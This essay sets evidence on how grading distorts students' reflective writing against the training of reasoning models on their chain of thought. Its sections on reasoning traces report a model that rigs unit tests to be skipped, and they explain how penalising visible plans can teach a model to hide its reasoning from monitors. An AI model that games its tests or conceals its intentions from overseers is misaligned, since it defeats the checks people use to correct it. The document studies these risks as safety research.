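# What graded reflective writing reveals about optimizing models on their own reasoning traces

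## Assessed reflection and model reasoning: the background

Reflective writing is a student's account of what happened in an experience, what they thought and felt about it, and what they learned. It is common in nursing and medical courses, many of which grade it. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text a language model writes while it works on a task, before it answers or acts. AI developers read these traces to find out what a model is doing. They can also count the content of a trace towards the score that the model is trained to increase. Teachers and developers both want to see the thinking behind a piece of work, and both can grade what they see. The question is how that grading affects the writing and the thinking behind it.

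Suppose a nursing student on a hospital placement misreads a drug chart and gives a patient a tablet two hours late. The patient is unharmed and nobody else notices. Her course requires a reflective account of the placement, and writing about the error might well help her. In *Solutions to bridge the theory-practice gap in nursing education in the UAE*, nursing students credited reflection with helping them to correct mistakes. An honest account would also show her tutor what to teach her next. But the account is graded, so before she writes she has to guess whether her tutor would take a frank description of the error as a sign of maturity or of carelessness with medicines. It would be safer to write about a milder incident that ends with a lesson.

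OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reproduces the trace of a model that was asked to make a software project pass its unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers write to confirm that code works. In the trace, the model planned a function that would make the testing program skip every check and wrote "This should skip all tests". It then put the function into the project. Anyone who reads the trace can see the cheating. If the developer then lowers the score of every attempt whose trace contains such a plan, the model might cheat less, or it might keep cheating but stop writing the plan down. OpenAI tried this and found some of both.

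### What reflective writing is for, and why courses mark it

Medical schools teach reflection so that students can learn from experience and monitor their own thoughts and feelings under pressure, according to *The reflective zombie* (de la Croix and Veen, 2018). Nursing educators give much the same reason. *Perspectives of Nursing Students on Promoting Reflection in the Clinical Setting* describes reflection as a critical look back at past experience that should change what the student does next. In both accounts, the value lies in the thinking, and writing is a means to it.

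The modern idea of reflection owes most to the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in *How We Think* (1910, revised in 1933) that reflective thought starts from doubt and goes on to test a belief against its grounds. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön applied the idea to the professions. He argued that skilled practitioners not only apply theory but also think about what they are doing, both while they do it and afterwards. In 1988 Graham Gibbs turned reflection into a cycle that a student could follow on paper, from description through feelings, evaluation, analysis and conclusion to an action plan. There are also shorter templates, such as "What? So What? Now What?", which is taught in a medical course that *The Interprofessional Clinical Experience* describes. De la Croix and Veen point out some irony in this history, since Dewey had offered reflection as an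 antidote to teaching that lays down the steps of thought in advance.

Educators began marking reflection once they came to treat it as part of professional competence. The review *Clinical teaching practices of nurse educators* places students' reflection under the evaluation of their clinical skills. A school that certifies competence cannot inspect private thoughts, so students have to demonstrate reflection as well as do it. De la Croix and Veen add that assessment drives how students learn. This gives courses a practical reason to mark reflection, since students with full timetables may neglect ungraded work.

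A marker then needs a rubric, a list of criteria. In *A pedagogical model to enhance nurses' ability to support patient learning*, teachers assessed one written assignment on criteria that included whether the student "describes own learning", and sorted another into bands from high quality to fail. Other teachers look for depth. *Learning to care* applies a four-level scale to medical students' essays. The lowest level is unfocused description, followed by a factual report with no sign of its effect on the writer, then an exploration of emotions and beliefs, and finally "committed reflection", in which students discuss what they learned and how they feel they have changed.

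Marking of this kind is summative assessment if it counts towards a grade. Formative assessment gives the student only feedback. A course can require structured reflections without grading them. *Systems thinking as the integrative competency in undergraduate Family Medicine education* describes two compulsory reflections of 500 to 700 words each, in a fixed four-part format, which the course treats as a teaching method and "not an assessment artifact". Under formative assessment, the student with the drug chart can make an admission and get help without losing marks, although she may still worry about what her tutor thinks of her. Under summative assessment, the same paragraph has to both inform the tutor and earn her a grade, and *Learning to care* records the concern that students write to fit what assessors expect.

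### How a grader trains a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and the grader can be a program or a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how a reasoning model was trained this way. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and a template with separate spaces for the reasoning and the answer. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each a reasoning trace followed by an answer. A program checked the answers by comparing them with known solutions in mathematics and by running the code against test cases in programming. Attempts earned a further reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning in the space provided, whatever the reasoning said.

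The algorithm compares the 16 attempts with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If 4 attempts are right and earn 1, and 12 are wrong and earn 0, then ignoring the formatting reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

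The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the trace. A grader that checks only the answer therefore still changes the traces, because lines of reasoning that tend to end in right answers become more common. In DeepSeek-AI's run, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer and contained more checking and rethinking, although nothing in the reward specifically rewarded length or checking. They also mixed English and Chinese and were often hard to read, and the reward did not penalize either problem.

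The simplest graders receive only the answer, as in the mathematics and programming tasks above. When DeepSeek-AI later trained the fuller model, DeepSeek-R1, on general requests, it used a second model to judge helpfulness and gave that judge only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

A model that works as an agent also opens files, edits code and runs commands, and a grader can receive a record of these actions along with the result. Such a grader could mark down the coding model for disabling the tests, even without reading its reasoning trace.

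A grader can also be given the trace. To judge harmlessness, DeepSeek-AI scored the entire response, including the reasoning. It also rewarded traces for the proportion of their words in the target language, accepting slightly worse performance for more readable text. This report uses "content grading" to mean any setup in which the reward depends on the content of the trace, and not only on the answer or action. The harmlessness score is a clear example, while the language reward is a marginal one because it depends on the words in the trace but not on the plans they describe.

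Suppose that only 4 of 16 attempts pass a set of tests, all by cheating, and that 2 of those 4 state the plan in their traces. A grader that checks only the test results gives all four an advantage of +1.73. If the grader also reads the traces and awards 0 to any attempt that states a plan to cheat, the two that omit the plan rise to +2.65, and the two that state it drop to −0.38, the same as the failed attempts. Training then favours leaving the plan out. But if a few of the 16 attempts had solved the task honestly, the penalty would have raised their advantage too, so the result depends partly on how often the model solves the task honestly and how often it cheats without stating the plan.

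The nursing student knows her reflection will be marked, so she can decide what to leave out and choose the safer incident. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to omit the plan without any such decision, even if the model has no information about the grader, provided that some attempts happen to omit it. This difference is a good reason to treat the likeness between marked reflections and graded traces as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from both fields.

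### Reading a trace and rewarding it

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. The skipped tests are an example. The problem extends beyond coding. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use model-based graders for its mathematics and programming tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace, the actions or both to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to monitor the traces and actions of a more advanced model during its training. When staff noticed a new hack, they repaired the flaw in the task that had allowed it. The monitor's verdicts were not part of the reward in that run. If OpenAI had subtracted points for each flag, the monitor would have become part of the grader, like a tutor who marks a student's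 journal instead of only reading it. Much of the confusion about "supervising" reasoning comes from using that word for both monitoring and grading.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risks, extends the definition to whether the system is working as intended. The paper counts actions, outputs and anything else available as evidence, so a model can be monitorable without a reasoning trace if its actions are simple enough to check.

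Faithfulness, a narrower property, is how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer. One way researchers test it is to alter a trace and check whether the answer changes. A trace can be strong in one property and weak in the other. If it omits most of the steps behind a piece of code but includes the plan to skip the tests, it is not very faithful, but a monitor can still detect the plan. A trace in a private shorthand might track the model's computation closely and be useless to any reader. Similarly, a student's reflection can leave out most of what the student felt on the ward and still show a tutor that the chart was misread.

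Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse measure once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and it is the general reason to expect trouble when reflective writing or model reasoning is graded. The law does not specify how much worse the measure becomes. A student who writes to a rubric may learn to reflect along the way, and a penalty on plans to cheat may reduce cheating, so how much information survives the grading is an empirical question.

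### The 2025 warning about fragile monitorability

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organizations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that readable traces offer an unusual opportunity for safety, that it may be fragile, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

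Their case for monitoring reasoning traces has two parts. On hard tasks, a model may need to write its reasoning out. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each piece of text passes through a fixed number of processing layers, and a result from a late layer can re-enter an early one only as text the model has written. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. On easier tasks, a model may write its reasoning out only by habit. Monitoring that relies on this habit can still catch misbehaviour, but a clean trace is then weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

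Korbak and colleagues described several ways in which the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning traces could be lost. One is direct supervision of the trace, since rewarding shorter, more valid or less offensive reasoning may make the trace reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. The others can happen even if no grader reads the trace. More training on answers alone could make the trace drift away from readable English. Training the final answer to look good could also alter the trace, because the same network writes both. Even repairing tasks after a monitor exposes a hack, as OpenAI did, might select for less revealing traces over successive training runs. New architectures might reason internally without writing anything down.

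They did not call for a ban on content grading. They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results and use them when deciding what to train and release, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if its traces became less informative during training. They accepted that a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and only slightly reduced monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, keeps the same exception in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice", but allows that future research may favour supervising the reasoning even if monitoring suffers. The remaining disagreement is over how much supervision improves behaviour and how much it reduces monitorability.

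Later evidence supports the worry about fragility. Drawing on the AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, partly because their base models can do more reasoning without writing it out. That change would continue even if every developer stopped grading the content of traces.

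## How students write when reflection is graded

The nursing student who replaces her drug error with a milder incident is made up. It is hard to establish how many real students do the same, because tutors usually have no other record of the event. Most researchers have asked students directly, in anonymous surveys or in conversation. A sizeable minority admit to bending the truth, and some describe in detail how they do it. Others, sometimes in the same study, say they work harder at reflecting when it is graded.

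### What students admit in surveys

In a survey published in 2013, third-year physiotherapy students reported how truthful they were in reflective essays on clinical encounters that counted towards their grades. The essays followed a modified version of Gibbs's reflective cycle. Of a possible 48 students, 34 took part, anonymously and online, and 68% of them (about 23) said they were at least 80% truthful about their experiences.

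The phrase "80% truthful" is ambiguous. *The Relationship Between the Grading of Reflective Journals and Student Honesty* (Genua, 2019) restates it as being truthful 80% of the time, which suggests that four in five essays were true and the fifth was not. It could equally mean that every essay was largely true, with a few details altered. A tutor would want to know which, because an almost entirely accurate essay can still omit the only thing that mattered. The nursing student, for example, could describe a month on the ward accurately but not mention giving one tablet late.

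The physiotherapy students generally agreed that reflective practice was important for their growth as clinicians, but they questioned whether a reflection had to be based on a real event. They have a point, since a student can think hard about an imaginary patient, but the tutor would learn nothing from that essay about how the student had treated real patients.

For a doctoral dissertation, Genua tested directly whether grading and honesty go together, inviting about 1,249 students at five nursing programmes in the American Midwest to complete an anonymous questionnaire. Only 53 completed it, fewer than half of the 113 that Genua had calculated the study would need. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Genua grouped the statements into scales. Students with higher scores on the "grading" scale tended to have higher scores on the "honesty" scale, with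 a correlation of 0.375 (p = 0.006) on a measure that runs from −1 to 1.

We can learn very little about grading from that result, even though it appears to favour grading. Genua asked for each student's age, gender, programme and semester, but not whether the student's own journals were graded. The five "grading" statements are opinions about grading, and they point in different directions. One is that the student agrees with the grading of reflective journals, and another is that the weight of the grade affects the student's truthfulness. The scale's average score, 2.97, is the average of the five statements as they stand, so students who approved of grading and students who said it made them less truthful would both have raised their scores.

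The honesty scale has a similar problem. It combines the view that honesty is important with the complaint that it is hard to be honest in a graded journal. Unless Genua reversed the scoring of the complaint, some of the positive correlation could come from students who said in two places that grades make them less honest. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on a scale move together, was 0.115 for the grading scale and 0.215 for the honesty scale. Researchers usually look for at least 0.70.

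The statements about embellishment formed a much more coherent scale, with an alpha of 0.895. Its correlation with the grading scale was 0.155, which was not statistically significant, but grading could still affect embellishment. With 53 students, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.41, which includes a moderate correlation, and the grading scale's weakness as a measure applies here too.

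In the dissertation, Genua asked students whether they had always been honest in their reflective journals. Thirty said yes, 16 said no and 7 did not answer, so about a third of those who answered admitted to some dishonesty. About a third of the physiotherapy students also fell short of 80% truthfulness, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the two surveys worded their questions differently. A student who was 85% truthful would have counted among the more honest group in the physiotherapy survey and, if she answered candidly, among the dishonest group in Genua's.

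### Invented reflections that earn good marks

The most detailed admissions come from Australian medical students. For *They liked it if you said you cried*, Birden and Usherwood (2013) ran five focus groups with 40 students from three medical schools in New South Wales. All the students were in the last two years of their course and on year-long rural placements. The groups spent five and a half hours in total discussing the teaching of professionalism, which the students took to mean mainly ethics, communication and general conduct. All three schools used written reflection to teach and assess professionalism.

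One student reported that their first reflection was true and failed, while their later ones were fictional and received the top mark. The true account had not fitted "the criteria, the formula", but the student wrote the fictional ones to follow the criteria throughout. Another comment explained why fiction was easier and added that the assessors "liked it if you said you cried".

The nursing student has something to hide, whereas the medical student's true account apparently wasn't embarrassing but didn't earn marks. Real events often lack the material that graded reflection rewards. If nobody noticed the late tablet and the patient was fine, an honest account might contain little emotion and no turning point, and students have a reason to add them if the rubric gives marks for both. Grading can therefore distort an account even when the writer has done nothing wrong. Reassuring students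 that they won't lose marks for admitting errors would remove the motive to hide them, but not the motive to add material that earns marks.

Birden and Usherwood found that the students saw this as an expedient way to get past a trivial requirement, not as dishonest. The students constantly talked to one another about the ethical problems they met on placement, and one mentioned discussions around the kitchen table. The researchers judged that this was critical reflection and not just swapping stories. So the students seem to have kept reflecting, while their written work became worthless to the school as evidence of it. Birden and Usherwood worried that students who learn to go through the motions of professionalism may never come to believe in what lies behind it.

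There are reasons to discount these findings somewhat. No student in any of the groups dissented. Birden and Usherwood suggest that the students' views had converged over years of living and studying together, and that the groups may have been a welcome chance to vent. They considered whether dissenters felt intimidated, but thought it unlikely among such confident people. The students also disliked nearly everything about how their schools taught professionalism, including the lectures and the lecturers, so some might have treated an ungraded exercise on the same course with equal contempt.

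Truykov (2023), in *Medical students' honesty in summative reflective writing*, searched six databases and found ten papers that met the criteria, seven primary studies and three expert opinion papers. Overall, the review found that students "game the system" by tailoring their reflections to the assessment criteria, although one paper described students as honest. The review strengthens the case that gaming is common enough for researchers to keep finding it, but doesn't show how common it is. Birden and Usherwood use the same phrase, and their focus groups may well be among the seven primary studies, so the two should not count as fully separate evidence.

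### What students leave out, exaggerate and confess

Students can mislead a tutor by holding things back as well as by making things up. *Making Stuff Up*, a study of 23 students and 7 teachers on a postgraduate dietetics course, quotes a student who was willing to write about feelings but couldn't see how to open up fully in marked work. A high proportion of the students feared being judged. Another student admitted fudging some of what they had learned, and making things up, to match the marking schedule. The teachers said little about assessment when they described teaching reflection, which suggests that they may not have known how much marking shaped what they read.

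For *Traces of self*, Ross (2011) interviewed students whose grades or entry to a profession could depend on their online reflective writing. The students generally had a good idea of which kinds of story were acceptable on their course, and they paid attention to their teachers' signals about this. They were also strategic about how personal to be, and often left out what they considered private. *Through the looking glass* (Campbell and Rogers, 2022), a review of research on dental education, reports that students censor themselves more when they expect an evaluator to see the content as negative.

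Omission is the student response to grading closest to what a coding model does if it keeps cheating but stops writing down its plan to cheat. Leaving things out takes less effort than making things up, and is harder to catch because everything the student does write may be true.

Students also exaggerate their feelings, as the remark about crying indicates. Genua cites earlier nursing literature that makes the same point about students who want a passing grade. Some rubrics encourage this. The four-level scale in *Learning to care* ranks an exploration of emotions above a factual report that shows no effect on the writer, so a student who was unmoved by an event has an incentive to pretend otherwise. A tutor can sometimes check what happened on a ward, but has almost no way to check how a student felt about it. A student can also hide a real feeling and substitute a more presentable one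 in the same essay.

Students can also make a safe confession. *The reflection game* (Macfarlane and Gourlay, 2009) compares reflective assignments to reality television, where participants have to display their faults and then show that they have changed. It offers mock advice on how to win. According to a summary by the blogger pcorsini in *Reflective assignment, gamed* (2023), the student should first humbly admit to mistakes, for which the workplace is a good source, and then show that the revelation has converted them. Ross describes a related argument made in 2004 by the nursing scholar Janet Hargreaves, that only three kinds of story are legitimate in assessed nursing reflections: valedictory, condemnatory and redemptive. Roughly, these are the case that went well, the case that went badly, and the failing that the writer has put right.

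*The futile quest for honesty in reflective writing* (McGarr and Ó Gallchóir, 2020) argues that students can use self-criticism as well as self-praise to manage a reader's impression of them. It places the techniques students use to present themselves well on a continuum between the two. The paper therefore disagrees with teachers who treat more self-critical reflections as more honest, as teachers often do when they tire of self-praise and ask for more honesty. For example, the nursing student might confess that she was too quiet in team meetings and resolve to speak up. The confession may be true, but it does her no harm, makes her look humble and perceptive, and fills space where she would otherwise have written about the drug error.

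An admission of fault is evidence of candour only if candid students are more likely to make one than students who are performing. If 70% of each group admit to a fault, the tutor cannot use the admission to tell which group a student belongs to. Rewarding self-criticism brings the two rates closer, because it gives the performers a reason to confess as well. A confession would still be informative if the rubric did not reward it, or if it could harm the student.

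### The expected form

In *‘I comply but deeply resent being asked to do so’*, a chapter of *Demystifying Critical Reflection* (2024), Szenes and Tilakaratna examined students' reflective writing instead of asking students about it. They collected 64 reflective journals of 1,000 words from a business course at a large Australian university and analysed the six with the highest marks and the six with the lowest. Students had to reflect on their own behaviour in a multinational team, identify the cultural value behind it, and explain what this taught them about working with others.

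One of the top-scoring writers admitted to "discounting" behaviour in a team with three Chinese members. He traced it to individualism, which he described only in positive terms, while presenting his teammates as less able. Szenes and Tilakaratna comment that he excuses himself by citing his values. This is a rather ugly form of the safe fault, since he flatters himself by confessing. The lowest-scoring writers were also self-critical, but they described their Chinese values, such as humility and listening, as weaknesses in an Australian classroom. Evidently self-criticism earns marks only when it takes the form the course expects.

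Earlier work by Szenes, Tilakaratna and a colleague had described that form as a sequence of stages shared by high-scoring reflections in business and social work. The student describes an experience, examines the assumptions behind it, resolves to learn from the mistake and pledges to do better with the new knowledge. These stages closely match the steps in templates such as Gibbs's cycle, so a formulaic essay is weak evidence of insincerity. A student who really did reflect would probably follow the same steps, having been taught them, which makes it hard for the tutor to tell sincere essays from insincere ones.

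Tigane (2021) found a milder version of this in a doctoral study of master's programmes at a British university, which drew on interviews, classroom observation and documents from creative writing, management and other courses. The students valued reflection and said it helped them to engage critically with their own learning. But when the writing was for assessment, they treated it more instrumentally, which inhibited them from using it to explore and experiment. Their command of the language also affected how well they could reflect in assessed writing, so a student may use a stock phrase because of limited English rather than a lack of candour.

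More recently, students have been able to have chatbots write their reflections for them. *Is reflective writing a valid summative assessment in the era of GenAI?* (Furzer and Newton, 2026) reviewed 18 publications and concluded that health students and clinicians are doing this. In a 2024 survey of 211 British doctors, more than half had used AI. The most common use was writing reflective pieces for their portfolios, reported by 37.1% of those who used generative AI. The respondents were qualified doctors and doctors in training, and their portfolios served both assessment and professional development, so the figure does not transfer directly to students writing for a grade. Another survey in the review found that medical students in Japan were significantly more enthusiastic about using AI in reflective reports in 2024 than in 2023.

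A chatbot makes all of these earlier responses easier. A student no longer has to know which story the marker expects, or work out how someone who had been moved would sound. Furzer and Newton also describe people having chatbots ask them probing questions. This might deepen their reflection, though the evidence is mostly case studies and opinion. The finished text doesn't show which way a student used the chatbot.

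### Complying by disclosing more

The phrase in the title of Szenes and Tilakaratna's chapter comes from a complaint published in 2006 by a nursing student named Sinclair-Penwarden, not from their business students. Entering a dying patient's room had brought back the smell of her father's hospice room when she was 11. She wanted to discuss such things only with her husband and her best friend, but her university expected her to write about them. When tutors returned earlier reflections and asked for more detail about her feelings, she supplied it but resented having to.

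This case differs from the rest of the evidence because the pressure of assessment seems to have produced more disclosure. If what the student wrote was true, her tutors learned something they would not otherwise have known, but this was to her detriment, and they probably had no use for it. Grading does not always reduce what a text reveals. It increases whatever the marker asks for, and sometimes a student responds with the truth because she has not thought of inventing something or is unwilling to.

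*Pretending to be authentic* (2018) studied 20 Australian undergraduates in social work and human services who had a history of childhood adversity and whose courses required them to write reflectively about their childhoods for assessment. The requirement had a sensible purpose, since a social worker's past can affect how she treats clients. But the students found the task performative, and the study concluded that it was not a useful way to develop critical reflection. Answering honestly would have been unusually hard for everyone in the sample, so the study shows how assessed reflection can fail under strain but doesn't show how it works for a typical student writing about a team project.

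### Students who work harder for a mark

*Making Stuff Up* also contains some of the better evidence in favour of assessment. Some of the dietetics students said they tried harder and produced better work when a reflective activity counted. The study links this to earlier research which found that assessment gives reflection legitimacy and encourages students to persevere. But some students who began by reflecting sincerely because the course required it held back after receiving a poor grade.

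Ross notes that British universities have invested in systems that let students reflect voluntarily on their own development, but few students have used them. When a course includes reflection without assessing it, teachers often report confusion and modest participation. A tutor who removes the grade to get honest writing may therefore get hardly any writing.

In BMJ's *To grade or not to grade* (2019), Sophia Lalani, a student at UCL Medical School, and two of her teachers describe an anonymous questionnaire of students who had each written two graded 1,000-word reflections. Opinion was polarised. Many students valued reflective writing, appreciated the grading and found a high mark gratifying, and they largely welcomed the individual feedback from tutors. Many others felt that reflection is too personal to grade and that a low mark implies they have reflected "incorrectly". Lalani, who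 had relished one such essay herself, could see how specific criteria might lead to contrived writing. The article gives no numbers, so the balance of opinion is unknown.

Campbell and Rogers cite a similarly mixed reaction among medical students who wrote essays about placements in palliative care. The students found the essays rewarding and thought they had learned more from the placement, but they also called the essays burdensome, contrived and intrusive. Genua's respondents were less enthusiastic. On the five-point scale, they rated the various benefits of reflective journals between 3.5 and 3.9 on average, but gave an average of only 2.6 both to grading itself and to the statement that it improves their critical thinking.

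Grading can increase a student's effort while making their writing less candid. In an invented example, 30 students in a class of 100 write a voluntary reflection, and 27 of them are candid. No study described here supplies real numbers. When the course makes the reflection compulsory and grades it, all 100 write, and 65 are candid. The tutor now has more than twice as many candid accounts, and more students are getting practice. But the share of essays that are candid has fallen from 90% to 65%, so an essay that reports no problems is less reassuring than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the tutor mainly wants students to reflect or mainly wants to find out what happened on the ward.

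### Limits of the evidence

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported, and it could understate or overstate how much students game their reflections. Students who lie in a reflection for a grade may also underreport that lying in surveys, even anonymous ones. In a focus group of friends, students may exaggerate their gaming because the group enjoys stories about fooling the examiners. None of these studies compared the reflections with an independent record of what the students had done.

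The samples are small and probably unrepresentative. The physiotherapy survey had a good response rate, at 71%, but covered only one year group on one course. About 4% of the students Genua invited replied. Birden and Usherwood's participants were all on rural placements. Most of the studies concern health professions, where admitting a mistake may have consequences beyond a grade.

None of these studies is a controlled comparison, in which researchers assign some students to write a reflection for a grade and others to write the same reflection without one. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the dishonesty grading causes, since people also embellish stories and leave out embarrassing details when no grade is at stake. Still, when a student reports writing a fictional reflection because a truthful one failed, it is reasonable to believe that the marking was the cause in that case.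 The evidence supports the claim that grading leads some students to distort their reflections, but it is not enough to estimate how many do, or how much more they distort than they otherwise would. Campbell and Rogers call for more research on whether formative and summative assessment differ in their effects.

The effect of the grade is hard to separate from other pressures. Some British dental students altered their portfolio reflections because they knew a mentor would read them, and this might happen without any marking. At UCL, some students worried about confidentiality after the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor tried for manslaughter, because the contents of her reflective portfolio might have reached the court. Campbell and Rogers state that the criminal proceedings did not use her reflections, but that the case still made health professionals more cautious. A student with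 that case in mind has good reason to be guarded even in an ungraded journal.

A student who knows that her tutor will read her journal may change what she writes even if it isn't graded, whereas monitoring a model's reasoning trace does not by itself train the model to hide anything. Some of the apparent effect of grading in the student studies is therefore probably an effect of being read, and that part is a poor guide to what grading a trace's content does to the trace.

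A medical or nursing school could separately measure how grading affects what students admit and what they learn. Students would work through a simulated shift while staff recorded every mistake. The school would then randomly assign them to write a reflection that a tutor grades, one that a tutor reads but does not grade, or one that goes only to researchers under a code number. The researchers would compare the share of recorded mistakes that each group mentioned. A follow-up shift would show whether the graded students had learned more, even if they had admitted fewer mistakes.

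## What a mark for reflection measures

De la Croix and Veen doubt that sincere reflections earn better marks than performed ones. If they did, marking could still work when students bend the truth. They ask us to imagine two third-year medical students with the same IQ, grade average and score on a questionnaire about reflective skills. The students hand in identical reflective reports and both get an A−, although one has reflected and the other has only pretended to.

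### The reflective zombie

De la Croix and Veen call the pretender a "reflective zombie", after the philosopher David Chalmers's zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that lacks consciousness. No way of marking could separate the two students, because their reports are identical by stipulation. The same would be true of two identical mathematical proofs, one of them memorised. The worrying claim is the empirical one that real students can produce the signs of reflection without reflecting. If that were very hard to do, zombies would be rare and an A− would still be good evidence of reflection.

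De la Croix and Veen think reflection is easy to fake, because a rubric can only score outward signs. They treat reflection as a private experience, and argue that a teacher can no more deny that a student has reflected than tell someone they don't have a headache. Teachers therefore score phrases and stated emotions, which students can learn to supply. Questionnaires have the same weakness. A student who reflected and one who faked it would both say yes to the item "I take a close look at my own habits of thinking", which appears in one of them. The headache comparison goes a little too far, though, because people's later behaviour is often decent evidence of what they have thought about. A student who has really thought about a misread drug chart should be less likely to misread the next one.

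According to de la Croix and Veen, having to demonstrate reflection also changes it, because a silent dialogue with oneself gains an audience. A student who would normally think things over while listening to music or talking to friends has to worry about wording and structure instead. Another student might have a profound insight but lack the language to express it.

Honest reflection can also lose marks because it doesn't take the expected form. De la Croix and Veen give the example of a student who reflects and concludes that everything is fine as it is, which doesn't suit a course that expects reflection to change behaviour. The REFLECT rubric, a widely used scale from medical educators at Brown University, gives a rough idea of how many marks such a student could lose. *Added value of assessing medical students' reflective writings in communication skills training* (Franco, Franco and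 colleagues, 2020) used it to give 0 to 3 points for each of five criteria: moving beyond description, the writer's presence in the text, a dilemma, attention to emotions, and the meaning of the experience. An account with no dilemma and no emotion could get 0 on two of these, which would limit it to 9 points out of 15 however carefully the student had thought.

De la Croix and Veen do not want courses to abandon compulsory reflection. They describe a colleague, a family doctor, who felt she was faking it when she started to practise but gained real insight and confidence by doing what people expected of her. Similarly, a student who starts by going through the motions of reflection may end up actually reflecting.

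### Ten minutes of conversation

De la Croix and Veen also say that teachers probably wouldn't need more than ten minutes with either student to get an idea of who had reflected. They offer no data for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody has access to another person's reflection. The claim is plausible for a student who invented the patient, because a teacher can ask something the essay did not anticipate, such as what the patient said when the tablet finally arrived, and the student has to improvise. But a student who was there and never thought about it again can answer that question easily. A fluent talker might also seem more reflective than a thoughtful but nervous student.

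Chan, Wong and Luo (2020) interviewed six markers in Hong Kong for *An exploratory study on assessing reflective writing from teachers' perspectives*. Four favoured some form of spoken reflection, but two warned that students might find it uncomfortable or be too nervous to speak freely.

The nearest thing to a measurement is a Qatar University study, *Construct validity of an instrument for assessment of reflective writing-based portfolios* (Kassab, Bidmos and colleagues, 2020), which compared medical students' portfolio marks with their tutors' ratings of professionalism, communication and participation. The correlation was 0.50. The tutors had spent between 8 and 20 sessions with each group, much more than ten minutes, and nobody asked them to identify pretenders, so the claim remains untested. If anything, the result counts slightly against de la Croix and Veen, because the written marks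 agreed to some extent with the judgement of people who knew the students.

To test the claim properly, researchers could ask some students to reflect on a real event and others to fake a reflection on one. Teachers who did not know which students had faked their reflections would then interview each student for ten minutes.

### Agreement between markers

Researchers who defend reflection marks often start by showing that markers agree. Agreement is a form of reliability, the consistency of a score across markers, occasions or pieces of work. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Two markers who scored essays by word count would agree perfectly, but their scores would not be a valid measure of reflection.

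Dulloo, Vedi and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Medical Education*, report near-perfect agreement between two teachers who independently graded reflections by 19 medical students in India. The intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between students with the differences between markers, was 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the teachers gave the same grade to only 12 of the 19 texts (63.2%), which Dulloo and colleagues call below the acceptable level. The correlation was still high because the grades ran from E to B3, nine steps apart, and the teachers never differed by more than two steps, so they ranked the students in almost the same order. The 0.967 is also the reliability of the two teachers' average grade. The plain correlation between one teacher's grades and the other's was 0.945.

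None of this shows that the teachers measured reflection. They might have agreed about who had reflected most deeply, or about who wrote most fluently in the recommended form. Dulloo and colleagues accept that their rubric's validity still needs testing and suggest comparing its scores with other measures of reflection.

Even the agreement between markers may not carry over to another university. The developers of the REFLECT rubric reported agreement of 0.632 for its final version. In *The reliability characteristics of the REFLECT rubric for assessing reflective capacity*, Grierson, Winemaker and colleagues (2020) tested it at McMaster University in Canada and found agreement of 0.448 on the overall rating, which they class as poor. Their five raters were experienced educators who had attended a two-hour workshop on the rubric. Grierson and colleagues suspect that the developers agreed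 more because they had developed a shared understanding over repeated rounds of testing and revision. If so, high agreement partly reflects how long the markers have worked together.

Markers without that preparation may look for different things. In Chan and colleagues' study, six markers, most of whom had no training in the task, each read the same 135 reflections. Some looked for depth or self-awareness, one referred to word count, and another considered grammar. The markers noticed students giving "model answers" and questioned whether it was fair to grade students who were so conscious of being graded.

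A further problem is that the same student can score well on one essay and badly on the next. For *Considerations in the use of reflective writing for student assessment*, Moniz, Arntfield and colleagues (2015) had four trained raters score four pieces of writing from each of 107 medical students. The raters agreed reasonably well, with alphas of 0.72 to 0.82. But the correlation between one piece and another by the same student was only 0.23. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average over *n* pieces:

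reliability = 0.23*n* / (1 + 0.23(*n* − 1))

Four pieces of writing per student give a reliability of 0.54, and reaching 0.8 takes about 14. Moniz and colleagues conclude that a school would need 14 pieces, each read by four or five raters, to say anything meaningful about a student's general capacity to reflect. That is at least 56 readings per student.

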